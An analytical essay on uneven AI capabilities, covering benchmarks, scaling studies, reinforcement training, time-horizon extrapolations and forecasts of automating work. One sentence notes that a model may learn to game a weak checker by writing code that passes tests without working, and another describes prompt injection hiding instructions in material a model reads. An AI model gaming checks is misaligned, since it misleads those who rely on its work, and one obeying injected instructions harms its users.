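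Open problems in mathematics test AI on questions nobody has answered, and experts or software can check any proof it finds. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős uses unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. In a run with a fixed budget, AI solved 2 of 68, or about 3%. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra solved almost all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, which have known answers.

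The low score on the Erdős problems isn't evidence of jaggedness, since people had solved none of them. The score also depends on the budget. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how an unreleased Claude model worked on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The model generated more than 600 ideas, coordinated about 60 other agents and wrote about 31 million tokens (pieces of words). It did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on the predicted line from about 42% to more than 66%.

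In their own experiment, Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of coding agents a topic, the relevant literature and computing tools, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but estimate that a full review would take months and don't know how much of the work is new.

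This result is more favourable than that of Kirgis and colleagues, but the two studies set different standards. Gusev and Bernal Neira told the agents to verify results by proof or computation where possible, and they mostly report whether the work is correct. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, researchers decided whether to accept an answer to their own question. The agents also used different models, and Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that a limitation measured on one model is evidence only about that model at that date. The rejections from July may therefore not apply to the best models of November.

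Mollick's trials cover newer capabilities, and he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, which he defines as a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He says the model's unevenness no longer consists of simple errors or invented facts. The model had one set of agents check every word of its course on Auden and another compare its claims with the sources, but neither set flagged that the course was joyless. When he asked why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, the model wrote confident interpretations without considering what Auden had said about the poems.

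Once Mollick had pointed out each problem, the model corrected it in minutes. But it lacked the judgement to see that something was wrong, which is harder to train than a skill with automatically checkable answers. Such errors are therefore easy to miss when no expert is checking the work.

Early accounts of GPT-6.2 Astra also suggest that it is better at solving puzzles than at exercising judgement. It scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but users complained that it interrupted long tasks with strange questions, gave answers that were hard to interpret and repeated steps in loops, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), which relays a report by the technology site Wccftech. It scored 53 on one index of coding agents, the same as GPT-6 Astra. In *AI #197*, thezvi reports still using mostly Claude Opus 5.5.

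These complaints show that a model with a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 can still make ordinary errors of judgement. They don't show that getting better at learning new rules no longer makes a model more useful, because GPT-6 Astra had already scored 99.95% on the benchmark and its successor could hardly improve on that.

The evidence about taste is much weaker than the evidence about puzzles. Mollick didn't give the Auden assignment to people for comparison, and some of them would surely also have produced a dull website with tests. A fairer trial would give the same short request to web designers and a model, then ask judges to rate the first drafts without knowing which ones came from the model.

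## Does scaling make abilities more even, or does targeted training?

Newer models are often larger too, so a gain on a weak skill could come from their size or from other changes. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study from the research group MIT FutureTech. It covers 41 language models from June 2023 to August 2025 and thousands of written tasks from ordinary jobs. Larger models had their biggest advantage on short tasks, while newer models had about the same advantage on tasks of every length.

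### Larger models and newer models

The tasks come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. For each of 6,648 tasks, the researchers used one or two short scenarios written by GPT-5, and five of the models responded to each scenario. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation estimated how long the task would take a person and rated the responses from 1 to 9. The researchers didn't tell them the responses came from AI. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the response without edits, and 60% of the more than 60,000 ratings reached that level.

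Mertens and colleagues then related success to task length with the same type of curve that METR uses:

ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = intercept + slope × log₁₀(minutes of human work)

Here p is the chance of an acceptable response. A more negative slope means success falls faster as tasks get longer. The slope for all models together was −0.27, so a model that succeeds on 60% of tasks of one length would succeed on about 53% of tasks ten times as long.

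The slope was −0.32 for models with more than 100 billion parameters and −0.23 for smaller ones. It was −0.28 for models from 2023–2024 and −0.27 for those from 2025. The success rates below are calculated from the study's coefficients.

| Human time | Smaller models | Larger models | Models of 2023–24 | Models of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 63% | 73% | 63% | 71% |
| 100 minutes | 58% | 66% | 56% | 65% |
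| 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) | 52% | 58% | 49% | 59% |

Larger models score almost 10 points higher than smaller ones on ten-minute tasks but only about 6 points higher on 17-hour tasks. This makes their results less even, with a difference of 14 points between short and long tasks, compared with 11 for smaller models. Newer models score 8 to 10 points higher than older ones at every length, so the difference between short and long tasks is almost the same for both.

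More of the large models than of the small ones date from 2025, so Mertens and colleagues also estimated the effects of size and release date together. The pattern held. In that analysis, size matters more than release date on tasks of up to a little over an hour, and release date matters more on longer tasks.

The comparison has weaknesses as a test of size. The researchers had to rely on estimates of many models' sizes, which put OpenAI's o4-mini among the large models and GPT-5-mini among the small ones. The newer models also reflect every other change that developers made. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may need extra training in how to combine shorter steps, but their data can't confirm that the newer models had this training.

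### Differences between occupations

Success rates ranged from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69.0% for tasks in installation, maintenance and repair. The effect of task length varied even more, with a slope of −0.39 in personal care and −0.29 in computing and mathematics, but slopes statistically indistinguishable from zero in half of the 22 occupational groups. Some of those groups, such as law with 600 ratings, are too small to support much of a conclusion, but healthcare practitioners gave more than 5,000 ratings and their slope was only −0.06.

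Newer models improved by similar amounts in all but a few of the groups. This result agrees with METR's finding that time horizons grow at similar rates in several fields, and it covers many more occupations than METR's does.

However, these success rates don't show how AI compares with humans at each skill, because workers in each occupation applied their own standards and did not rate any human responses. The higher rate for repair than for computing (55.6%) therefore doesn't mean that AI is closer to replacing mechanics than programmers. The repair tasks also cover only work that a model can do in writing, such as drafting a maintenance plan.

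The sample leaves out many of the likely weak points. It excludes the 37% of O\*NET tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save less than 10% of the time. Each remaining scenario contained all the information needed, so the model didn't have to open files, use software or talk to anyone, and its response was limited to 700 words. A similar gain across these tasks shows that progress is broad within self-contained written work, but doesn't show that it is broad across whole jobs.

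These conditions may also explain why success falls so slowly with length. When Mertens and colleagues fitted METR's software data the same way, the slope was −1.08, or −0.99 without the shortest tasks. Errors in the workers' time estimates could explain the difference only if the typical estimate were wrong by a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible. They think a more important reason is that METR's tasks have more definite right answers. Another possibility is that a 700-word response to a 17-hour task leaves out much of the work that makes long tasks hard.

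The shallow slope makes time horizons misleading here. According to the study, the length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's usual estimates. But when success rates barely fall as tasks get longer, a small rise in success greatly increases that length. Success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. A field with a short doubling time can therefore be improving slowly, and comparing doubling times between fields with different slopes can misrank how fast they are improving.

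If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect the best models to produce acceptable responses to 88–97% of these tasks by 2030. They call this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

### Sudden jumps and backward steps

Earlier research on scale had found skills that did not improve smoothly with the rest. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described abilities that were absent in smaller models and appeared in larger ones. On one multiple-choice test, for example, DeepMind's Gopher did much better than chance once it had 280 billion parameters. The paper also noted that larger models could be more biased on ambiguous questions in one test of social bias. A contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize collected tasks on which larger models did worse.

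Some of the sudden jumps came from how answers were scored. Suppose an answer has ten parts and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model's accuracy on each part rises from 80% to 90% and then to 95%, its score on the whole answer rises from 11% to 35% and then to 60%. Mertens and colleagues cite research from 2023 that makes this criticism. The jump still matters to an employer who has no use for an answer with one wrong part.

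Later work found that scaling trends on individual tasks are hard to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed attempts to predict task scores from how well models predict text. The scores closely followed the expected straight-line trend in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend.

*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) tracked how performance gaps changed as training compute grew, using 255 models. Some gaps closed, including those between academic subjects, but others did not. This tests the effect of scale more directly than comparing commercial models does, because the researchers controlled the training. However, their models were tiny by commercial standards.

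The best-known warning about larger models came from a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Lexin Zhou, who also led the work on ADeLe, and colleagues. They compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families and found that larger models trained more to follow instructions got more questions right overall but still failed some easy ones. These models also less often declined to answer, so more of their failures were plausible wrong answers.

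Models were still failing easy tasks in 2026, when Kelly and colleagues tested them with their elementary prompts. The two studies used different questions, so they can't show how fast the problem is shrinking. The *Nature* result is consistent with the finding that larger models gain most on short tasks, because a short task can be very hard. For example, a lawyer may need only ten minutes to answer a question that most people could never answer.

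### Why more knowledge can leave the same pattern of gaps

Unevenness could survive scaling for a simple geometric reason. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, imagines tasks as points on a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answer at some points, which lie at random along the line, and estimates the others from the nearest known point on each side. Between known points the right answer wanders unpredictably, like a speck of dust drifting in water. The expected error is:

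expected squared error = (a × b) ÷ (a + b)

Here a and b are the distances to the known points on either side. The error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap. Its average over a gap is one-sixth of the gap's length.

Users meet the long gaps more often than a count of the gaps would suggest. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, compares the AI to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge covers 80% of the distance on long spans. The average span underfoot is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. With randomly placed points the effect is stronger. If there are λ known points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ long but the average task lies in a gap of length 2/λ. One-sixth of that gives the average error a user experiences:

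average squared error = 1 ÷ (3λ)

Gans treats scaling as an increase in λ. Doubling λ halves the average error. On the bridge, it shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, so the long spans are still four times as long as the short ones. Random gaps also vary just as much relative to their average length as before, because their standard deviation always equals that average.

In this example the difference between the spans narrows from 6 metres to 3, while the ratio stays the same. The share of tasks that miss a fixed standard shrinks much faster. Suppose a job can tolerate gaps up to a certain length and 41% of its tasks fall in longer ones. Gans's formulas imply that doubling the density of known points would cut that share to 9%, and doubling the density again would cut it to 0.3%. Relative unevenness could therefore last indefinitely even as nearly every task became safe to delegate.

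The constant ratio depends on the assumption that new known points land at random all along the line. Targeted training can put them in chosen places. Suppose each ten-metre stretch has an 8-metre span and a 2-metre span, and engineers add one pylon to each stretch. Putting it in the middle of the 8-metre span leaves spans of 2, 4 and 4 metres and cuts the average span underfoot from 6.8 metres to 3.6. Putting it in the middle of the 2-metre span cuts the average only to 6.6 metres and makes the profile more uneven. Gans likewise distinguishes investment in more regular coverage from investment in scale. He also notes that real coverage is denser in some areas than in others, which could leave hard regions even in a very large model.

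Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, make a similar argument about training. They treat the total adjustment that training can make to a model's parameters as limited, so devoting more of it to one skill leaves less for the others unless the skills share parts of the model. They predict that scaling up a narrow training objective will improve performance broadly but leave it uneven. Both papers are theoretical, and neither establishes how much real skills have in common.

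### Does training in mathematics help with other skills?

Training on verifiable rewards is a common way to target a skill. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes responses like the successful ones more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal proofs, factual questions and games as suitable subjects. A sound checker gives no reward for a convincing wrong answer, but a model may learn to exploit a weak checker, for example by writing code that passes the tests without working properly.

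If this training improved only the checkable skills, it would make a model's abilities more uneven whenever those skills were already strong. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, examined how far the gains spread. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, with answers checked automatically. They trained a separate copy on 5,000 conversation prompts using a reward model, an AI model that learns from human preferences how to score responses.

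| | Before training | After mathematics with checked answers | After conversation with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| Conversation (Arena-Hard) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Mathematics training raised the programming score by 24 points, although the problems contained almost no programming, but it did not improve performance in science. Conversation improved, but the gain on AlpacaEval 2 was less than half that from the reward model. Adding more checkable questions didn't close that gap. General-Reasoner, which other researchers trained from the same starting model on 46 times as many questions, drawn from many fields, scored only 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

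The gains in programming and conversation may exaggerate how much skill carried over. Qwen3-4B-Base had not yet received the usual training in answering users, so almost any training of this kind could teach it useful habits. Yin and colleagues checked this for mathematics and found that a drop in wrongly formatted answers accounted for very little of the improvement. The science results are also noisy because GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions. Training with either of two smaller reward models produced no gain on it.

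*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples in mathematics. After the model learned to imitate examples, its score on MATH-500 rose from 13% to 55%, largely because it began putting its answers in the expected form. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 65%, which is better evidence that mathematical skill carried over. Within the subject it was trained on, the model made its largest relative gain in real analysis, where its score doubled from 23% to 46% even though that branch supplied only 6.7% of the training problems.

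Conversation scores also need some caution because an AI judge assigns them and may share the reward model's preferences. But when Yin and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting on Arena-Hard, training with the reward model still led 77.0 to 62.8.

Their most encouraging result for making abilities more even came from mixed training. When half of the prompts were mathematical and half conversational, with one reward model scoring both, the model reached 78.6 on MATH500 and 76.6 on Arena-Hard. It kept nearly all of both gains, so a fixed training budget can improve two skills at once. Training by imitation did much more harm to other skills. After learning from 5,000 worked mathematics solutions, the same starting model fell from 43.4 to 10.1 on GPQA Diamond.

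These results only partly support each of Epoch AI's two explanations for the common factor. Programming improved without targeted training, as the "deep" explanation predicts, but conversation improved fully only with its own kind of reward, as the "contingent" one predicts. The experiments used small models, mostly with 4 or 8 billion parameters. Frontier models have already had far more training of both kinds, so more mathematics training may do less for their other skills. ADeLe's profiles also show a mixed pattern, since longer reasoning improved logic while knowledge depended mostly on model size.

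### Was the recent acceleration general?

Joel Becker argues that pre-training on a huge variety of text improves every skill, while post-training improves chosen ones, which suggests that recent gains were partly targeted. He says post-training is selective because developers have to build expensive practice environments for each kind of task, and the gains spread only partly to other tasks. He expects companies to choose targets roughly in order of value for money, which would explain their focus on software engineering and AI research.

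On this account, the skills developers favour improve in both stages, while neglected skills improve mainly in the first. Abilities become more uneven as long as developers train models' strongest skills, and could even out if developers turned to the weakest. Becker points out that companies could change their focus later.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides evidence about targeted training. The researchers fitted several kinds of trend to four measures of capability and tested how well each trend predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. A separate straight line for reasoning models described the progress best. It started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models.

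All three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers have focused their efforts and software can check the answers. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress may not have sped up as much in skills whose results are harder to check. Mertens and colleagues' job ratings cover a wider range of work and fit a steady rise, but they span only six quarters, which is probably too few to reveal a change of pace.

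The fourth measure, WeirdML's set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Its results are easy to check too, so checkability alone can't explain which skills sped up. Epoch AI suggests that the test's conditions may differ too much from recent training, since models get only five attempts and no outside tools. If that is right, even a programming skill can fail to speed up when developers don't train models on it in a similar setting. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models arrived, so it could have missed a real acceleration.

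Becker doubts that reinforcement learning caused the faster growth in METR's time horizons around 2024. He mainly suspects that METR's tasks have come to resemble the training tasks. He also thinks some of the harder tasks may favour AI because a model can check its score any number of times. Chance could also have played a part, since there are only about 20 useful data points. Epoch AI's results make chance less likely, because growth on two other measures sped up as well. They don't rule out his main suspicion, since mathematics and programming tests may all have come to resemble the training tasks.

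### Could developers fix each weakness in turn?

Helen Toner gives four reasons why unevenness might last even as AI keeps improving. One is that some tasks have results that are harder to check than others. A developer can't easily reward a good business strategy, because the results may take years to appear. Toner also mentions a parent arranging summer camps for several children, with different dates, friends and reviews to consider, which isn't intellectually demanding but is hard to score.

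The gains in conversation suggest that reward models are a partial answer. But they learn from people's preferences, so they work best when a person can judge a response by reading it. A reader can tell whether a strategy is clear and sensible but often can't tell whether it will make money.

Another reason is that the context needed for some jobs is easier to give a model than the context needed for others. A programmer can give a model an entire codebase as text. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages finances at Georgetown University using several awkward websites and partly outdated guidance. The colleague also has to know whom to ask for an exception and stay on good terms with them. A cleverer model wouldn't know any of this unless someone gave it access. An employer could improve its records and connect its software, but Toner thinks a system built for Georgetown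 would need rebuilding for the next organisation.

Some settings also include people who want the AI to fail. A customer-service agent may read messages from hackers, and a military system faces an enemy, but a model working with a scientist has no such opponent. One common attack, prompt injection, hides instructions in material the model has to read. Developers can train models to resist known attacks, but attackers then look for new ones, so no fixed level of resistance is enough.

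Toner's remaining reason is physical work, which she argues affects even jobs that seem purely mental. An event planner can do much of the work online but benefits from walking around the venue. Her husband, a chemist, builds parts for his equipment and works out why they don't fit. An experienced colleague could advise him remotely by video call, but that advice would draw on decades of handling equipment.

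On the opposing view, which Toner thinks could be right, AI systems will eventually do AI research and remove each weakness themselves. If these systems could build practice environments cheaply, that would address the cost Becker identifies, and developers could train thousands of obscure skills instead of having to choose a few profitable ones. Computer use shows that a weak skill can improve quickly once developers have a good test and a commercial reason to work on it.

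An automated researcher would still need to find out whether its changes worked. It could make millions of practice pictures with known answers for reading unusual gauges, but it would have to wait as long as a human researcher to see whether a business strategy succeeded, unless it could build a simulation that predicted real markets well. Context and physical access also depend on employers and equipment outside the laboratory. Automated research would probably help most with skills that developers have neglected but could easily test.

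Automated research would also improve the skills that are already strong. Mathematics and programming give an automated researcher quick and reliable feedback, so they might improve the most at first. Weak skills could then reach human level sooner than they otherwise would, while falling further behind the strongest ones. Toner's argument allows for this outcome. She accepts that AI may eventually do better than people at most or all things, but argues that the order in which abilities arrive, and the time between them, will matter a great deal along the way.

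## When would counting copies as workers become accurate?

Counting each copy of a model as a worker is accurate for a given kind of work once the model reaches human level at every skill the work needs, with the reliability the work requires. The model can still be much better at some of these skills than others. For example, a bookkeeper has to read invoices, use accounting software, do sums and notice when a receipt is missing. A model that is vastly better than people at sums and as good as them at the rest can stand in for a bookkeeper, but a model that is worse than people at noticing missing receipts can't, even if it is superhuman at everything else.

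How reliable a model must be depends on how its work is checked. If a program can check every result immediately, a model that succeeds on half the tasks can do that half unsupervised and leave the others to people. If nobody checks, the model has to fail no more often than a person would.

Employers can also change which skills a job needs by reorganising the work. AI companies used to make slides by having a model write code for them, and the results were a little dull. Google's NotebookLM instead draws each slide as a single picture, which became practical once image generation was good enough. The job no longer requires skill at laying out slides in code.

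### Will rising ability outrun the gaps?

Ethan Mollick writes in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that the writer Tomas Pueyo expects AI to outgrow its unevenness. Pueyo thinks human ability stays roughly constant while AI's grows quickly. A model might always be worse at running a vending machine than at mathematics, but that would hardly matter if it ran the machine better than any person.

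Mollick doubts that AI will be able to do everything people do, at least soon. His main example is the models' lack of lasting memory, which he thinks may be harder to fix than researchers expect. He also argues that a small gap can prevent automation. In one study, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took two days to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. This would have taken people about 12 years of work. The model screened over 146,000 citations and was more accurate than human reviewers, but it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. These limits caused less than 1% of the errors, but a person still had to handle them.

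Suppose an expert needs two days per review for such cases, or 24 days for all 12. At 230 working days a year, 12 years of work is 2,760 days, so each expert could produce 115 times as much as before. That would transform the field, but the gain would stop there however many copies were running, so counting every copy as a reviewer would still be wrong.

Pueyo's argument depends on every skill continuing to improve. If they all do, unevenness delays full coverage but can't prevent it. However, GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, as GPT-4 had. Mollick's argument is stronger for memory than for the Cochrane reviews, where the obstacle was partly a lack of access to files and email, which an employer could provide.

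Another of his examples is drug development. AI may find promising drugs ten times faster, but clinical trials still need patients and time. That limits what any extra researcher can contribute, human or AI, so it isn't a reason to count a copy as less than a worker.

Mollick also expects weaknesses to disappear suddenly. He borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes, who used it for the one problem that holds back a whole technical system. AI companies concentrate on such problems, and when they solve one, a lot of work becomes possible at once. Mollick says each advance so far has left other work that needs people. Neither he nor Pueyo, as Mollick reports him, says how long this will continue.

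### How long would one weak skill take?

A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on the rate of improvement. Suppose a model had a 50% time horizon of 2 minutes on some skill in March 2025, close to the estimate for computer use at that time, and the work consists of 40-hour tasks. The horizon has to grow 1,200-fold:

doublings needed = log₂(2,400 minutes ÷ 2 minutes) ≈ 10.2

The table uses a recent doubling time for software, a slower one near the long-run average, and the one METR found for Tesla's self-driving software. The last column requires 80% success, which typically shortens the horizon about fivefold and so adds 2.3 doublings.

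| Doubling time | 40-hour tasks at 50% success | 40-hour tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | August 2028 | May 2029 |
| 7 months | early 2031 | mid-2032 |
| 20 months | about 2042 | about 2046 |

If a job needs three skills, one from each row, the copies can't do the whole job even half the time until 2042. Making the fastest skill improve even faster wouldn't change that. If the slowest skill started at 16 minutes instead of 2, the date would come forward five years, to 2037. Halving its doubling time to 10 months would bring the date forward to September 2033.

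The 40-hour threshold is arbitrary, though some researchers use it. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a few of the 25 researchers interviewed in 2025 described progress from tasks of one or two hours to research projects of 40 hours or more. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used a much higher threshold. In April 2026 he estimated that automating a company's programming would take an 80% horizon of one year, down from his earlier estimate of three years. If a working year is 2,000 hours, the skill in the top row would reach that horizon in spring 2031. The group has since acknowledged that it may be wrong to assume any finite horizon would be enough.

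A long time horizon on METR's tests also wouldn't carry over fully to ordinary jobs, most of which involve other people and goals that a program can't score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

### Is the fastest path on course?

Computer use has stayed fairly close to the four-month path, which reaches 27 minutes in June 2026 and 38 minutes in August. OSWorld estimates were about 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.8 in June and 39 minutes for Claude Opus 5, released in July. If the horizon doubled every four months from 20 minutes in June 2026, 40-hour tasks would be possible in autumn 2028. The horizon might instead double every eight months if success depends more steeply on task length, and 40-hour tasks would then be possible in early 2031.

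Forecasts of AI progress in software can go wrong quickly. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, after Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at about 12 hours, she already thought her forecast was much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But the 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model's horizon could have been well below the path she expected or already above her forecast for the end of the year.

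Evidence from real work is less favourable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published about how their own staff use AI. He reports that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's results to these models would give task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

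The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap also arises because METR set task lengths by timing general programmers. An expert in the relevant field may need only a tenth as long, but correcting for that still leaves a three- or fourfold difference.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. From 16 minutes in October 2026, the 80% horizon would reach 40 hours in March 2029 if it doubled every four months. That is close to the table's May 2029, even though this horizon is for software and research work, supposedly one of AI's strengths. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. If that continues, even March 2029 is too early. A few months of data from one company aren't enough to establish the growth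 rate, but they are a good reason not to treat a METR horizon as the length of job a copy can take over.

### Forecasts of partial and full coverage

Published forecasts disagree partly because they set different conditions. The AI Futures Project defines two milestones that roughly correspond to covering one occupation and covering nearly all mental work. An "automated coder" is AI that a leading AI company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

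In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. The August edition, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), moved the group's dates slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. From that edition on, the forecasts apply only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it.

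The November edition has much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), every forecaster expects a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

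The biggest reason for the change was a METR investigation, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80% of the speedup to AI. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part most relevant to missing skills. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

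Other forecasters expect slower progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%. The forecasting site Metaculus has separate questions for "weakly general" and "general" AI. Weakly general AI has to pass a few language, mathematics and game tests. General AI has to pass harder tests and assemble a complicated model car, so part of the gap between the forecast dates reflects robotics.

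The Forecasting Research Institute's panel uses the most demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports the institute's survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100, and the dates below assume that this happens.

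| Forecast | What AI must be able to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Replace a company's software engineers | mid-2028 or mid-2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Replace a company's AI researchers | probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass the "weakly general" tests | August 2028 |
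| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass the "general" tests | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

Lifland and colleagues think there is a good chance that AI will automate nearly all mental work less than a year after it automates AI research, because automated researchers would speed up progress on everything else. That is plausible for skills with quick, reliable feedback, but less so for skills without it, such as business strategy. On Metaculus, the median dates for partial and full coverage are just over four years apart, though this difference need not equal the median forecast of the gap.

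The panel's dates may be late partly because its definition includes the word "every", so one occupation that AI doesn't cover delays the milestone even if AI covers all the others. The survey also took place before the METR investigation. According to Zvi, Lifland's own median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after that investigation. Because one report can move a forecast by three years, no date in the table is precise enough to plan around.

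MIT FutureTech projects that at most 88–97% of models' responses to individual written tasks will be acceptable in 2030. If a job consisted of ten such tasks with independent results, a model would do all ten acceptably between 28% and 74% of the time. Failures probably cluster in the same difficult jobs, so the real figure could be higher, but a model that did nearly all tasks acceptably would still leave many jobs incomplete.

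### What are copies worth while skills are missing?

Karnofsky assumed the AI had no missing skills when he estimated several hundred million copies. If a model lacks some skills, researchers have to combine the number of copies with the share of work those copies can do.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes between AI's efficiency and its capability in AI research. Efficiency is the amount of work a given set of computers can do on the tasks AI has mastered, so greater efficiency is like having more copies. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Traditional growth models add up all research labour as one quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outperform a renowned AI researcher. Tadepalli finds this implausible and treats research as a set of tasks that must all be done.

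As long as AI covers too few tasks to make full use of the copies, the formula is:

output = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here α is the share of tasks AI can do, L is the number of human researchers and X is the amount of AI labour, measured in researchers. The number σ describes how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is zero, research needs every task in fixed proportions. Tadepalli's main estimate of σ is 0.61, from an economic model by Epoch AI.

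The table applies the formula to one human researcher with 1,000 or 10,000 AI copies, each worth one researcher on the tasks it can do. The results are measured in human researchers.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Output with 1,000 copies | Output with 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 207 | 315 |
| 99% | 959 | 7,785 |
| 99.99% | 1,001 | 10,001 |

With half the tasks covered, another 9,000 copies add almost nothing. At 90% coverage, multiplying the copies by ten raises output by about half, while raising coverage to 99% more than quadruples output. At 99% coverage, counting copies as workers is nearly accurate for 1,000 copies but overstates the output of 10,000 by more than a quarter.

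Counting copies as workers becomes exact once the share of tasks that only people can do is no larger than people's share of the combined workforce. The more copies there are per person, the more of the tasks AI has to cover. With 1,000 copies per person, it has to cover 99.9% of them, and with a million, 99.9999%.

These results depend heavily on σ. With unlimited copies, output can rise to at most

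maximum output = L ÷ (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

At 90% coverage, the limit on output is about 370 times the human level when σ is 0.61, but only 10 times when σ is zero, the same as in a job where nine out of ten tasks are automated. Tadepalli considers values of σ from 0 to 0.83, so nobody knows how much a missing research skill limits output.

METR's horizons give a rough idea of how fast coverage might grow. If the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests holds for AI research, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Going from 90% to 99.9% coverage would then take about five doublings, or 22 months at the 131-day doubling time METR reports since 2023. Tadepalli's range for the distribution gives 15 months to more than four and a half years.

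But Tadepalli gets this conversion by assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. An uneven model doesn't behave like that. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, so AI would remain unable to do some short tasks for much longer than the calculation suggests.

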